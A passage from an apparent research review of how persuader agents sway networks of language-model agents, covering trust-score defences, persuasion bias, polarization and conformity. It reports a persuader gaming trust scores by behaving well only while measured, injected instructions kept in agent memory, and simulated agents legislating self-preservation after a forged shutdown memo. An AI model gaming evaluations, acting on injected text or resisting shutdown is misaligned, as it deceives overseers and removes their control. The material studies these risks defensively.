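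The experimental results roughly match the theory. As the groups grew from four to eight agents, the attack success rate generally fell, most clearly when the persuader was not the hub. Enlarging a hub network helped somewhat, which the formula for the honest agents' views doesn't predict, but it did not remove the hub's advantage. Larger groups also take more computation to run. The agents in a fully connected group of four read 12 messages per round in total, and those in a group of eight read 56.

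Other researchers are less optimistic about this defence. *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (2024) found that debate among language models is usually vulnerable to an adversary. *When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, 2026) concludes that neither more agents nor more rounds reliably protect a debate. In its experiments, a single adversarial agent lowered the group's accuracy by 10–40% and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%.

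The formulas suggest how both findings could be right. If a persuader is convincing enough to keep a fifth of the attention each listener gives its peers, the honest agents in a fully connected group with ψ = 0.5 settle at 0.17 whether there are six of them or 600. Extra agents help only when they draw attention away from the persuader. More rounds wouldn't help, since the honest agents hear the persuader again in each round and have no new evidence against it.

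Kraidia and colleagues also gave their adversary ways to improve its arguments. With Best-of-N optimisation, a model generates several versions of a text and keeps the one that scores highest. With retrieval, it can support its argument with material from documents. Both methods made flawed arguments seem more credible, and retrieval did so even when the documents were poor. An adversary that used them would be more likely to hold its listeners' attention as the group grew.

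The effect sizes in the two studies aren't comparable because Kraidia and colleagues report the change in overall accuracy, not an attack success rate.

### Firmer agents and the cost to agreement

A developer can make agents less susceptible by giving them stricter instructions, having them check claims against a verified database or telling them to examine a peer's reasoning before accepting it. Abedini and colleagues found that such changes usually lowered the attack success rate. When the hub agent was hostile, the average rate fell from 80% for highly agreeable, unpersuasive agents to 58% when only their agreeableness was reduced to medium, and to 43% when they were also made moderately persuasive. In fully connected groups, the combined change cut the rate from 41% to 21%.

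Abedini and colleagues say that the most consistent improvements came from making honest agents more persuasive, which lets them support one another against the persuader. This benefit also depends on network position. Leaves under a hostile hub can't communicate with each other, and making highly agreeable leaves moderately persuasive barely changed the persuader's success rate (80% to 79%). Ministral remained vulnerable whatever its instructions, and a hostile hub succeeded against it at least 73% of the time. They suggest that a model this small has trouble keeping to its assigned traits.

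Firmness also makes honest agents worse at correcting one another. Suppose five of six honest agents start at the right answer, 0, and the sixth starts at the wrong one, 1. In a fully connected group with equal trust weights, the Friedkin–Johnsen model gives the following final view for the sixth agent. The last column shows what happens if a persuader replaces that agent and never changes its view.

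| Susceptibility, ψ | Final view of the honest agent that starts wrong | Average view of the other five if a persuader takes its place |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.05 |

With ψ = 0.9, the group corrects its mistaken member but would also give in to a persuader. With ψ = 0.2, it resists the persuader almost completely, but the mistaken member hardly learns anything from the other five. With ψ = 0.5, the persuader has little effect, but the mistaken member still ends slightly closer to the wrong answer than to the right one.

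A firm agent that is honestly mistaken also pulls the others towards its error, much as a persuader does. Abedini and colleagues warn that less competent agents could distort the group's view in this way, and that firm agents may fail to agree on ambiguous or uncertain questions.

The attack success rate can't measure this drawback because it counts only changes from right to wrong. A group whose members ignored each other would have a rate close to zero, even though its discussion would be useless. To judge whether firmness is worth it, a developer would also need to know how often agents move from a wrong answer to a right one.

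### Trust weights based on past accuracy

Another option is to leave the honest agents open to persuasion but make them listen more to peers with a good record. Abedini and colleagues had the system's owner set trust scores from 0 to 1, using questions with known answers. The owner scored only each agent's first answer, given before its peers could influence it. During the discussion, every message carried its sender's score, and listeners were prompted to follow the highest-ranked agents instead of the majority.

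In the simplest version, the agents first answered ten warm-up questions, and each agent's score was then fixed at the square of its accuracy, so an agent that got 80% right received 0.64. The researchers tested this with moderately agreeable and moderately persuasive honest agents, using every model except Gemini. The attack success rate, averaged over the five models and all positions, fell from 22% to 7%.

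A second version started every agent at 0.5 and updated the scores on a random fifth of the questions. If W is the score, each update is

e = c − W, m′ = 0.8m + 0.2e, W′ = W + 0.4m′,

where c is 1 for a correct first answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the owner keeps the score between 0 and 1. The value m carries over part of the earlier adjustments, so one unlucky answer doesn't change an agent's score much. This version lowered the average rate to 12%, though for MiniMax it rose from 10% to 16%.

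An agent can exploit fixed trust scores by behaving well while the owner is measuring it and badly afterwards. When the persuader did this, the average success rate rose to 73%, far above the rate without any trust scores. Combining the warm-up with later updates to the scores brought the rate back down to 22%.

| Model | No trust scores | Fixed scores | Fixed scores, gamed | Updated scores, gamed |
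|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |
| Average | 22% | 7% | 73% | 22% |

Continued updating therefore undid most of the damage from gaming, but on average the group was no safer than without trust scores. Ministral and Qwen still did better with them, while the other three models did worse.

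Slow updates may cause part of the remaining loss. If a persuader starts with a perfect score and no earlier adjustments, and always gives a wrong first answer, its score falls below one half after four updates and reaches zero after seven. Updates happen on a fifth of the questions, so the first takes about 20 questions and the second about 35. A faster rule would lower the persuader's score sooner but would also penalize honest agents more for occasional mistakes.

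The agents' instructions may have made gaming more effective than the scores alone would have. Suppose a persuader has a score of 1 and a listener's four honest peers each have 0.81, which corresponds to 90% accuracy. If the listener divided its attention in proportion to the scores, the persuader would get about 24% of it, slightly more than the 20% it would get from an equal split. But the agents' instructions were to let the highest-ranked peers dominate, so a small lead in the scores could decide the answer.

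Abedini and colleagues describe the gaming test as a worst case, because the persuader knew which questions belonged to the warm-up. But other conditions favoured the defence, since the owner had enough questions with known answers to keep testing the agents, and the persuader gave wrong answers throughout the main test. A persuader targeting only one decision could answer everything else correctly and keep a high score until that decision came up. Abedini and colleagues acknowledge that such selective attacks may need other defences, and they leave networks without a central owner to future work.

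## How claims travel through larger networks of agents

In a network of dozens of agents, one claim can reach the same listener by several routes. A listener who hears it from three peers may count it as three pieces of evidence, even if all three got it from the same persuader. *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) uses the term "persuasion bias" for this failure to account for repetition. The bias gives well-connected people extra influence over a group's opinion, whether or not they are better informed.

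### One estimate counted twice

Suppose four colleagues want to predict how many people will attend a talk. Ana expects 80, while Ben, Carla and Dev each expect 40. All four have equally good, independent information, so their best combined estimate is the plain average, 50. Ana talks to the other three, who talk only to her. In each round, everyone averages their own current estimate with the ones they hear.

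| Round | Ana | Ben, Carla and Dev |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 40 |
| 1 | 50 | 60 |
| 2 | 57.5 | 55 |
| 3 | 55.6 | 56.3 |
| Limit | 56 | 56 |

Ana has the best possible answer after the first round, but then moves away from it because she treats her colleagues' revised estimates of 60 as new information. Each 60 is only the average of her own 80 and a 40 that she has already counted, so she is mistaking her original estimate for support from others.

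The group settles at 56, which gives Ana's first estimate a weight of 40% instead of the 25% it should have. If Ben had expected 80 and the other three 40, the group would have settled at 48 because Ben has only one person to tell, even though the information would have been just as good.

To avoid the mistake, the colleagues would have to know who talks to whom. Ben could then work out that Ana's 50 already includes everyone's estimate, adopt it and stop. A language-model agent may not be able to do this, because a claim can be relayed without its source. The averaging models described earlier make the same mistake in every round, since a peer's message keeps its full weight in round ten even if it contains almost nothing new.

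*A Model of Persuasion* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2000), an earlier paper by the same economists, describes such listeners as acting as if the people they hear were a representative sample of everyone with useful information. Weaver's participants made a similar error when they took one speaker's repetition as a sign of wide support. With persuasion bias, though, the speakers are different people, which makes the error harder to notice.

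The theory also predicts that people's political opinions on many subjects will line up along one left-right scale. If people keep averaging opinions over the same network, the disagreements that last longest follow the same division of the network on every issue. Page (2020), in *An indirect test of the persuasion bias*, checked this prediction against a large survey of political opinions in France just before a presidential election, and found that the opinions were far from lining up. This counts against the long-run prediction, but people could still count repeated claims twice. Their opinions may not line up because they talk to different people about different issues and because new events keep giving them new things to disagree about.

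### One persuader in five networks

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), by researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles and Salesforce, studies how claims spread through networks of 18 to 42 agents. The researchers used only the pattern of links from five small Twitter networks, without the users or their tweets. In half of the runs, the most-followed agent argued for a policy statement, such as "The sale of new gas-powered vehicles should be banned by 2035". In the other half, a second persuader, placed fairly far from the first, argued against it.

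Each run lasted ten rounds. The persuaders acted first, then the other agents read a feed of up to ten posts with some of the replies. They chose from nine actions, such as commenting, reposting, liking or following. Posts by agents they followed were always eligible for the feed, and other posts had a 30% chance of being eligible.

After each round, the researchers asked every listener how far it agreed with the statement, with seven options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They read the model's probability for each option and combined them into a stance,

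b = (0·p₁ + 1·p₂ + 2·p₃ + 3·p₄ + 4·p₅ + 5·p₆ + 6·p₇) / 6,

where p₁ is the probability of "strongly disagree" and p₇ that of "strongly agree". A model that gave equal probability to "neutral" and "lean to agree", for example, would have a stance of 3.5/6, or about 0.58.

The study has 4,400 runs, covering every combination of 55 statements, five networks, four models, and one or two persuaders, with each combination run twice. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Pro, and newer models have since overtaken all four.

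The networks differ most in density, the share of all possible links that exist. In the densest, 30 agents have 565 of 870 possible links (65%), so the average agent follows about 19 others. The other four have densities of 10% to 26%, and in the sparsest the average agent follows between two and three others. The table shows the share of listeners whose stance rose by at least 0.10 over ten rounds, moving towards the persuader who supported the statement.

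| Model | One persuader, densest network | One persuader, sparser networks | Two rivals, densest network | Two rivals, sparser networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22% | 74% | 64% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 83% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 31% | 70% | 49% | 37% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 52% | 69% | 68% | 55% |

A lone persuader swayed far fewer agents in the densest network than in the others. The researchers think other agents' messages drowned it out, much as extra honest peers reduce a persuader's trust weight in the Friedkin–Johnsen model.

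Work on peer pressure suggests that this dilution could be stronger than averaging implies. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) told agents what share of their peers disagreed with them on a yes-or-no question. The agents hardly reacted until the share passed a threshold, then changed their answers sharply. Gemini 1.5 Flash needed more than 70% of its peers to disagree, while a minority was enough for ChatGPT-4o-mini. One persuader among 19 peers is only about 5% of them. An agent that averages would still move a little, whereas an agent with a threshold might not move until relays had joined the persuader.

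But the densest network also differed from the others in that nearly all its agents started out agreeing. The researchers set each listener's starting stance by its closeness to the persuader, from 0.1 for the most distant to 0.9 for the closest, and in the densest network nearly everyone was close. An agent that starts at 0.9 would have to reach 1 to count as having moved. The low percentages may therefore mean that most agents had little room to rise, and one dense network is not enough to separate this explanation from dilution.

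### Why extra messages made no difference

The researchers also logged every post each agent saw and tested whether agents that saw more of the persuader's messages in a round shifted their stance further in that round. With a single persuader, they did not. Each additional direct message was associated with a change in stance of between −0.0007 and +0.0007, depending on the model. Under the strictest statistical controls, the largest figure was +0.0009, so even 50 messages would add up to a change of less than 0.05.

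This is hard to reconcile with a study in which one persuader seems to have moved most agents in the sparser networks. One possible explanation is that the first few messages caused nearly all of the change. GPT-4o's stances did rise early and then level off, but those of GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash climbed more steadily, which fits this explanation less well.

The starting stances could also hide an effect. Agents close to the persuader probably saw the most messages but had the least room to move, which would make the messages look less effective than they were. The strictest controls account for each agent's previous stance, which should remove much of this problem. With these controls, the estimates for direct messages became positive for all four models but stayed tiny.

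Another explanation is that the researchers measured an agent's stance while the feed was still in its context, so the measurement partly reflects whatever the feed contained at that moment. An extra post for one side changes the balance of the feed when two sides compete, but hardly changes it when nearly every post with a clear position already supports that side. Similarly, extra copies of a claim in retrieved documents seemed to matter only when there was a rival claim.

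The persuader may also have caused less of the movement than the percentages suggest. All 4,400 runs include at least one persuader, so the results can't be compared with how far the agents would have drifted without one. In the runs with a single persuader, no listener was told that it disagreed. Even an agent with an assigned stance of 0.1 was told that it had no strong opinion yet, and an answer of "neutral" scores 0.5. If the percentages measure movement from the assigned stances, many agents would seem to move towards the persuader in the first round without any persuasion.

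A small additional test shows that the persuader's message did matter in some cases. In 32 runs, the researchers reversed the position in the opening post and kept the network and agents the same. With GPT-4.1 and one persuader, the average stance rose by 0.05 between rounds one and ten with the original post and fell by 0.11 with the reversed one. With GPT-4o, it still rose slightly after the reversal, which the researchers attribute to the model's strong prior view.

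The feed and the starting stances seem to me the most likely causes, but an experiment could settle this by randomizing how many of the persuader's posts each agent sees and assigning starting stances independently of position. The researchers leave the second change to future work.

### Two rivals and their relays

With one persuader, average stances moved towards the persuader and away from the model's default view, which is its answer with no assigned stance and no feed. Stances finished much closer to that default when there were two persuaders. The topic mattered more than the network. Agents stayed below neutral only on cultural and social norms, the one topic on which both GPT models leaned against the statements by default.

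The share of GPT-4o agents that ended up opposed rose from 4.5% with one persuader to 25.5% with two competing persuaders. With two, 57.8% of GPT-4o agents started out neutral and then changed direction at least twice, about three times the share with one. That increase calls for some caution, because the rules for assigning stances made neutral starts more common with two persuaders, and even fairly small swings counted as changes of direction.

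With two rival persuaders, the number of messages an agent saw did predict how much its stance changed. The table shows the change in stance associated with each additional message. A relayed message is one that started with a persuader and reached the agent through a listener whose stance was on that persuader's side.

| Model | Direct, in favour | Direct, against | Relayed, in favour | Relayed, against |
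|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.0055 | −0.0069 | −0.0003 | −0.0017 |
| GPT-4.1 | +0.0042 | −0.0055 | +0.0004 | −0.0022 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | +0.0025 | −0.0037 | +0.0005 | −0.0004 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | +0.0031 | −0.0050 | +0.0002 | −0.0053 |

Each message had a small effect, but agents saw about 50 from each side. The researchers calculate that, over a run, direct messages in favour had a combined effect of 0.16 to 0.26, and those against had one of 0.22 to 0.32. Both effects kept their direction in all 11 topics and under every set of controls.

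The persuader arguing against the statement had more influence per message with every model. Negative arguments may be more persuasive, as they often are with people, but the wording of the statements or the persuaders' different techniques could also explain the difference.

Relayed messages had much less influence than direct ones. Those against the statement had a combined effect of 0.015 to 0.053 over a run, roughly a tenth of the direct effect. Gemini-2.5-Pro was the only model for which a relayed message had as much effect as a direct one. The evidence for relays is also weaker, because the effect was no longer statistically reliable when the researchers controlled for network and topic, and became reliable again only when they also controlled for each agent's previous stance.

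Agents that passed on a persuader's position had usually moved towards it first. An agent can also help a claim spread without writing anything, since likes raise a post's rank in other agents' feeds. Likes made up 76–80% of GPT-4.1 listeners' actions in the runs with one persuader.

A developer who read only the listeners' messages would miss most of their changes in stance. Only 0.18% of the messages stated a reversal of view, and 12.4% softened an earlier position. By the second or third round, however, 94% used at least one persuasion technique that a persuader had already used, such as pointing to what others believe.

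The same problem would affect anyone studying Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, from its public posts. Agents there could post similar opinions because they influence one another, because they run on the same model, or because their owners gave them similar instructions. To show influence, a researcher would need to compare agents that saw a post with similar agents that did not, and ideally measure their stances separately from what they post.

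### Manipulators who push a network apart

A persuader may want to divide a network instead of winning it over. *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan, 2026) simulated this on networks from Reddit and Twitter, mostly with GPT-4.1-mini. Opinions ran from −1 to 1. At each step, one agent wrote a short post, and every agent linked to the writer read it and reported a new opinion.

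The researchers measured polarization as the variance of opinions and extremization as their average distance from zero. If half the agents were at −1 and half at 1, both measures would be 1. If all the agents were at 1, extremization would still be 1 but polarization would be 0.

The researchers turned two, four or six agents into manipulators by moving each to the extreme it already leaned towards. Persistent manipulators stayed there, while susceptible ones could still change position. The persistent ones increased polarization much more, and the effect of the susceptible ones often faded as other agents drew them back. Adding manipulators made polarization rise faster and further. Manipulators had the greatest effect when they were spread across communities on both sides of the issue.

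Some of the difference between persistent and susceptible manipulators may come from how often they posted, rather than from never giving way. The researchers raised the persistent manipulators' activeness, which sets how often an agent posts, to the maximum of 1, but raised that of susceptible manipulators by only 0.5. An ordinary agent with an activeness of 0.1 would thus reach 0.6 as a susceptible manipulator and 1 as a persistent one, and would post about two thirds more often as the latter. Both measures also include the manipulators' own opinions, so those who stay at the extremes raise the figures a little even if nobody else moves.

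The agents also could not tire of a manipulator's repeated posts, because the prompt for each new opinion contained the agent's current opinion, its stubbornness and one post, but no record of earlier posts. Repetition could influence an agent only through the opinion it carried forward, much as in the averaging models.

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues then tried two kinds of countermeasure, one of which used moderators who either stayed neutral or took the opposite side to most of their neighbours. The contrarian moderators generally worked better than the neutral ones against manipulators, but they could increase polarization when there were no manipulators, because they introduced extreme opinions.

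Other countermeasures changed the network as a whole. The researchers added neutral posts or random earlier posts to what agents read, created new links between agents, or had listeners ignore half of the posts from agents with strong opinions. They also made every agent post more often, which had a notable effect because it reduced the manipulators' share of the conversation. All of these measures limited the damage, but they generally did not bring polarization back to the level seen without manipulators. The trends were similar with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, though effect sizes varied.

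### Claims that return from memory

These simulations end after a fixed number of steps, but agents with long-term memory can bring a claim back days later. *MemHarmBench* (2026), a test of prompt injection in agents with memory, separates storing an injected rule from acting on it later. An agent may store a rule and never use it, or apply it in a later session after the text that contained it is gone. The same distinction would be useful for studying false claims.

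Emergence AI built a platform for running groups of agents over long periods. *Emergence World* (2026), the paper that describes it, proposes studying whether an attack on one agent spreads and how the population detects it and recovers. According to Inc. Russia, the company later ran eight virtual towns of ten agents each. Seven towns used a single model each, and one used a mixture. Most ran for 16 days, but the town running on Grok 4.3 failed on the fourth day, so only the other seven faced attacks.

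In the first attack, between days four and seven, agents received a link to a malicious page, then messages with malicious instructions in the text. Agents in all seven towns recognised the danger and warned others, yet some continued to interact with the content, and a few saved it in long-term memory as useful technical information. One agent tried the link again about 46 hours after the attack ended. Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway* notes that a check immediately after the attack could have suggested that the problem was over.

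A later attack used a false claim instead of prompt injection. On the tenth day, every agent saw a forged memo from the town's administrator, warning that humans were preparing a law to shut down advanced AI systems, including the agents' own world. Within 78 minutes, the Gemini town passed a law to preserve its legacy. In the DeepSeek town, several agents checked the claim and published a correction after two hours and 45 minutes, but the false claim kept circulating. The Claude agents took two days to correct it publicly, and by then they had built other ideas around the supposed threat.

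The researchers showed the memo to everyone at once and the agents kept the claim going themselves, so no persistent persuader was involved. The agents also had some reason to believe the memo, because it appeared to come from someone with authority over the town. Press accounts of one run per town can't show how much of the claim's survival was due to memory and how much to agents repeating it to one another. An experimenter could separate the two by removing the claim from some agents' memories after the correction, then comparing what those agents and the others said and did several days later.

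## Which agents and people give way

In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, susceptibility (ψ) is the exact share of a listener's settled opinion that comes from its peers. But an experimenter sees only that an agent or person changed an answer, which can happen for reasons other than peer influence.

### Other reasons for a changed answer

Suppose an agent names John Wyndham as the author of *The Kraken Wakes*, then switches to Muriel Spark after a peer disagrees. Its first answer may have been a pure guess. It may have considered both names and given Wyndham a probability of only 0.55, so any objection could change its answer. If the objection came from its user, it may have switched to be agreeable, which researchers call sycophancy. Or it may trust this particular peer and would have ignored the same message from anyone else.

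Researchers can test these possibilities separately. Asking the question several times without a peer exposes many guesses, and the agent's initial probabilities show how confident it was. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) compares users who state an opinion with users who also claim expertise. Any extra yielding to the claimed experts reflects trust in the speaker, so it belongs in the trust weight w and not in ψ. Expressing doubt can also change answers. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4–11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and 15–34% under explicit false pressure.

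A test that stops after one exchange can also fail to distinguish an agent that changes its view slowly from one that resists changing it. For example, two agents might both move from 0 to 0.2 after hearing a persuader state 1 once. The first has no attachment to its original view but keeps 80% of its current view each round (γ = 0, α = 0.8). The second is strongly attached to its original view but has no inertia (γ = 0.8, α = 0). If the persuader keeps repeating the claim, the first agent approaches 1, while the second stays at 0.2.

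### One exchange with a dissenting peer

Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, ran single exchanges of this kind between seven open-weight models. The models judged whether short texts were sarcastic, answered yes-or-no commonsense questions, and classified statements as positive or negative. Two models first answered separately, each with a short explanation. When they disagreed, one saw both answers and explanations and judged again. The researchers ran each round ten times and measured the increase in the probability that this model would give its peer's answer, from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete change every time).

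The table shows the average shift in the largest model from each family when its peer ran on a different one.

| Listener | Sarcasm | Commonsense | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.65 |

Persuasion depended more on the listener than on the speaker. Across models and tasks, average shifts had a standard deviation of 0.19 between listeners and 0.10 between speakers. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) likewise found differences in susceptibility but no stable hierarchy of leaders and followers.

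A model's consistency when alone did not predict its resistance to persuasion. Gemma gave the same answer all ten times for 98% of the sarcasm texts, yet it was the easiest model to persuade. More consistent models tended to be more susceptible (the rank correlation was 0.61), although four models and three tasks provide only 12 data points. Consistency also does not imply knowledge, since Gemma gave one particular label all ten times to 92% of the texts, although the two labels were about equally common in the data. It seems to have been applying a default answer, which a peer's explanation could easily change.

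Model size also did not reliably predict which agent gave way. Averages calculated from the study's detailed results show that the Gemma model with 4 billion weights shifted the one with 27 billion by 0.81 on sarcasm, 0.51 on commonsense and 0.81 on sentiment, while the larger model shifted the smaller one by 0.90, 0.50 and 0.77. Size did seem to matter in the Qwen family, where the large model shifted the small one by 0.49 on sarcasm and the small one shifted the large one by only 0.16.

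Resistance also depended on what the prompt contained. On sarcasm, Qwen-72B moved 0.13 towards Llama's answer in the main experiment. It moved 0.53 when the researchers removed both models' explanations, and 0.76 when they removed Qwen's own earlier answer and explanation. Llama moved 0.53 towards Qwen's answer in the main experiment, and the same amount without its own earlier answer. A system that shortens discussions by dropping an agent's first answer could therefore make some agents much easier to persuade.

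Some firmness comes from having better arguments. GPT-OSS wrote explanations that averaged 23 words, while Llama's averaged seven and often just asserted a label. When the researchers swapped the models' answers and explanations, so that each model saw the other's as its own, Llama's shift fell from 0.58 to 0.43 and GPT-OSS's rose from 0.11 to 0.39. Both models apparently gave more weight to GPT-OSS's reasoning, whether it appeared as their own or as a peer's.

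Disagreement occasionally made a model more confident in its original answer. This backfire effect occurred in about 15% of the sarcasm exchanges, 12% of the commonsense exchanges and 7% of the sentiment exchanges, and was strongest in Qwen-72B.

The averages combine results that differ greatly by direction. On sarcasm, GPT-OSS moved Llama by 0.90 towards the label that Llama usually gave, but by only 0.25 away from it. Laustsen and colleagues weight these two cases equally, although the first covers 267 texts and the second 7,000, so the figures in the table may differ considerably from how often a model would yield in ordinary use.

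### Stronger models

The models in that study are well behind the best of 2026, but *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tests stronger ones, including Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September. The test is named after Solomon Asch, a psychologist who showed that people sometimes go along with a group's plainly wrong answer. In one item, the intended word was "wanton". As pressure increased over four levels, the gain for "senseless" grew from 4 points to 97, while "limited", which means something quite different, gained nothing. Even a leading model can give way almost completely, but in this item it did so only when the rival answer was defensible.

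Susceptibility also varies with the situation. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) estimates the persuasive effect of Claude Opus 4.6 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in four settings. The effect was close to zero in two, +0.64 in another and −0.20 in the last.

The persuader can also matter a great deal. In one of those settings, four models from other families had no effect on GPT-5.4 Mini, while GPT-5.4 had an effect of +0.38. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested whether persuaders do better against models from their own family. Claude Opus did in most conditions, by 15 to 57 percentage points. For GPT-5.4, the difference was +18 points in one condition and −19 in another.

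Laustsen and colleagues found that GPT-OSS moved 0.67 towards a copy of itself on sarcasm but only 0.14 towards other models. This comparison isn't quite fair, because two copies can disagree only on texts for which the model gives inconsistent answers. On texts for which both models gave inconsistent answers, there is still a large gap on sarcasm (0.67 versus 0.17) but almost none on sentiment (0.79 versus 0.76). A group whose agents all run on one model may be easier to mislead with a persuader that runs on the same model, but the evidence is mixed.

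### Drift in debate and reinforcement of existing views

Language-model agents may favour one side of a debate before a persuader joins. Cau and Pansanella (2025), in *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, simulated debates over several rounds and found that groups consistently moved towards agreement. The agents accepted their peers' views selectively and were more open to opinions that fitted the framing of the discussion. Logical fallacies also significantly influenced them. A persuader that can choose the wording of the question might therefore gain an advantage before sending its first message.

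*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) uses both a statement and its negation to separate the effect of framing from the model's own view of the topic. An agent that drifts towards agreement with both is responding to the framing, while an agent that drifts towards one and away from the other probably has a view on the topic. The choice of model also matters. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) notes that earlier work had not compared rival formulas across several language models under the same conditions.

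Conversations generally become more agreeable as they go on. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that the average agreement score rose from 0.279 in the first three turns to 0.688 around turn 20, while rebuttal fell from 0.157 to 0.061. An agent that yields late in a discussion may be following this trend, so an experiment on persistence needs a comparison conversation of the same length.

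A persuader can also push an agent further in a direction it already favours. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) created 3,309 personas from responses to a US social survey and had Llama-3.1-8B play each one. A second agent, the influencer, identified a belief that mattered to the persona, such as the idea that time outdoors improves well-being. The persona also picked a belief it cared little about from a list that included "Mountains are more inspiring than beaches". In each 30-turn conversation, the influencer tried to make the persona more extreme about one of the two beliefs.

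The researchers instructed the influencer to hold the same position throughout, which made it a persistent persuader. They set its feelings at 100 out of 100 towards the belief's supporters and 0 towards its opponents, and its willingness to pay for the cause at $10,000 a month. In the control conversations, a neutral influencer discussed the same belief. Every five turns, the researchers asked the persona how important the belief was, how it felt about supporters and opponents, how much money and time it would give, and whether it would join a potentially violent protest or go to war for the belief.

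All six measures rose relative to the control, whichever belief the influencer promoted, and they rose more for the belief that already mattered to the personas. When the researchers tested different tactics on important beliefs, most measures climbed early and then levelled off or fell. No tactic was consistently best. The shift also spread to a related belief but barely to the unimportant one, which suggests that the personas were not simply giving higher scores on every question. Repeating the experiment with Qwen3-8B produced a similar overall pattern.

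The two kinds of belief differ in subject as well as importance, so the comparison between them is less clear than it looks. A strong commitment to meaningful work is easier to imagine than a strong preference for violets over roses. Isolating the effect of importance would require personas that disagree about how much the same belief matters. The influencer also never argued against a belief the persona held, so the results show how an agent becomes more extreme, not how it gives up a position.

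The control may also exaggerate the effects. Its influencer had instructions to give no money or time to the belief, while the other influencer had instructions to give $10,000 and 80 hours a week. If either influencer mentioned its own figures, the persona could have copied them without caring more or less about the belief.

### Whether a new opinion reaches behaviour

A persona that offers money in a questionnaire doesn't have to pay it. Jeong and colleagues tested whether persuasion affects what an agent does by trying to change agents' opinions on subjects such as university tenure before giving them the unrelated coding and research tasks described earlier. The agents ran on three small models: GPT-4.1-nano, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Llama-3.1-8B.

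In a separate test of opinions, many agents switched sides without receiving a persuasive message, so the results need to be compared with a baseline. With GPT-4.1-nano, 63–69% of agents switched sides after a persuasive message and kept the new position, but so did 52% of agents that had received none. Llama did the same in 87% of cases without persuasion and 66–81% with it, so its changes of opinion are weak evidence that the messages had an effect.

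In the coding and research tasks, agents that had changed their minds did not differ reliably from those that had not. None of the pooled differences in execution time, the number and type of code revisions, or the activity, breadth and depth of web research was statistically significant. Agents with different personas sometimes moved in opposite directions, which could reflect real effects that cancel out or just noise.

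Jeong and colleagues did find an effect when they skipped persuasion and put a belief directly into the task prompt. The prompt told an agent that it believed a claim and should let the belief influence how it framed issues and weighed options. These agents made 26.9% fewer searches and visited 16.9% fewer distinct pages than agents told to stay neutral. Agents told to disbelieve the claim behaved much like the neutral ones.

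| Condition | Average searches |
|---|---|
| Questions about the agent's stance only | 2.5 |
| Claim in the prompt, agent neutral | 4.3 |
| Claim in the prompt, agent disbelieves it | 4.4 |
| Claim in the prompt, agent believes it | 3.2 |

The result is harder to interpret because the agents in the first row, which had only answered questions about their stance, searched less than any of the others. The choice of baseline therefore mattered more than the belief. The experiment shows that text in the prompt can change how an agent works, but not that a persuaded agent carries its new opinion into an unrelated task.

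An opinion is more likely to affect an agent's choices when the task is about the same subject. In the experiments by Geng and colleagues described earlier, the task and the opinions shared a subject, and agents' choices gradually followed their changed opinions. That kind of effect is enough for a persuader that wants a group to book a certain hotel.

### Which people give way

How strongly people hold a view is one of the better predictors of whether they will give way. Research that Seckin and colleagues summarise finds that strong, central attitudes are more stable than weak ones and predict behaviour better. People whose answers vary each time they are asked may not have a real attitude, so a large shift in their answers could mean that they had no opinion rather than that they readily gave one up.

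Strong views protect mainly against opposing messages. According to the same summary, people often find a message most persuasive when it fits what they already believe, and AI systems that uncritically validate users' views can make those views more extreme. So someone who would never change sides could still be easy to push further in the direction they already lean.

Knowledge protected Weaver's students but not Fazio's participants, perhaps because it helps people only if they use it when judging a claim. Attention to accuracy may then be less a trait of certain people than something a task can encourage in almost anyone. Asking people to judge a claim when they first encounter it seems to have this effect.

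The evidence on age and personality is much weaker. Several of the repetition experiments described earlier tested only students, so they can't show whether older people respond differently. Older people could be harder to persuade because they may know more facts, or easier to persuade because they may have more trouble remembering where they heard a claim.

Small effects make such differences hard to detect. If repetition affects one half of the population more than the other, and the gap is half as large as the average effect, detecting the gap takes about 16 times as many participants as detecting the average effect. Simulated people can't replace human participants. The personas in the radicalization study had ages and levels of trust, but Seckin and colleagues warn that AI agents are not models of humans.

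### Correcting a mistake or giving in

Suppose two agents each face 100 challenges to their answers, and the challenger is right in half of them. The first agent accepts 45 of the 50 good corrections and five of the 50 bad ones. The second accepts 25 of each. Both change 50 answers, so a test that counts only changes would give them the same score, although only the first distinguishes good corrections from bad ones.

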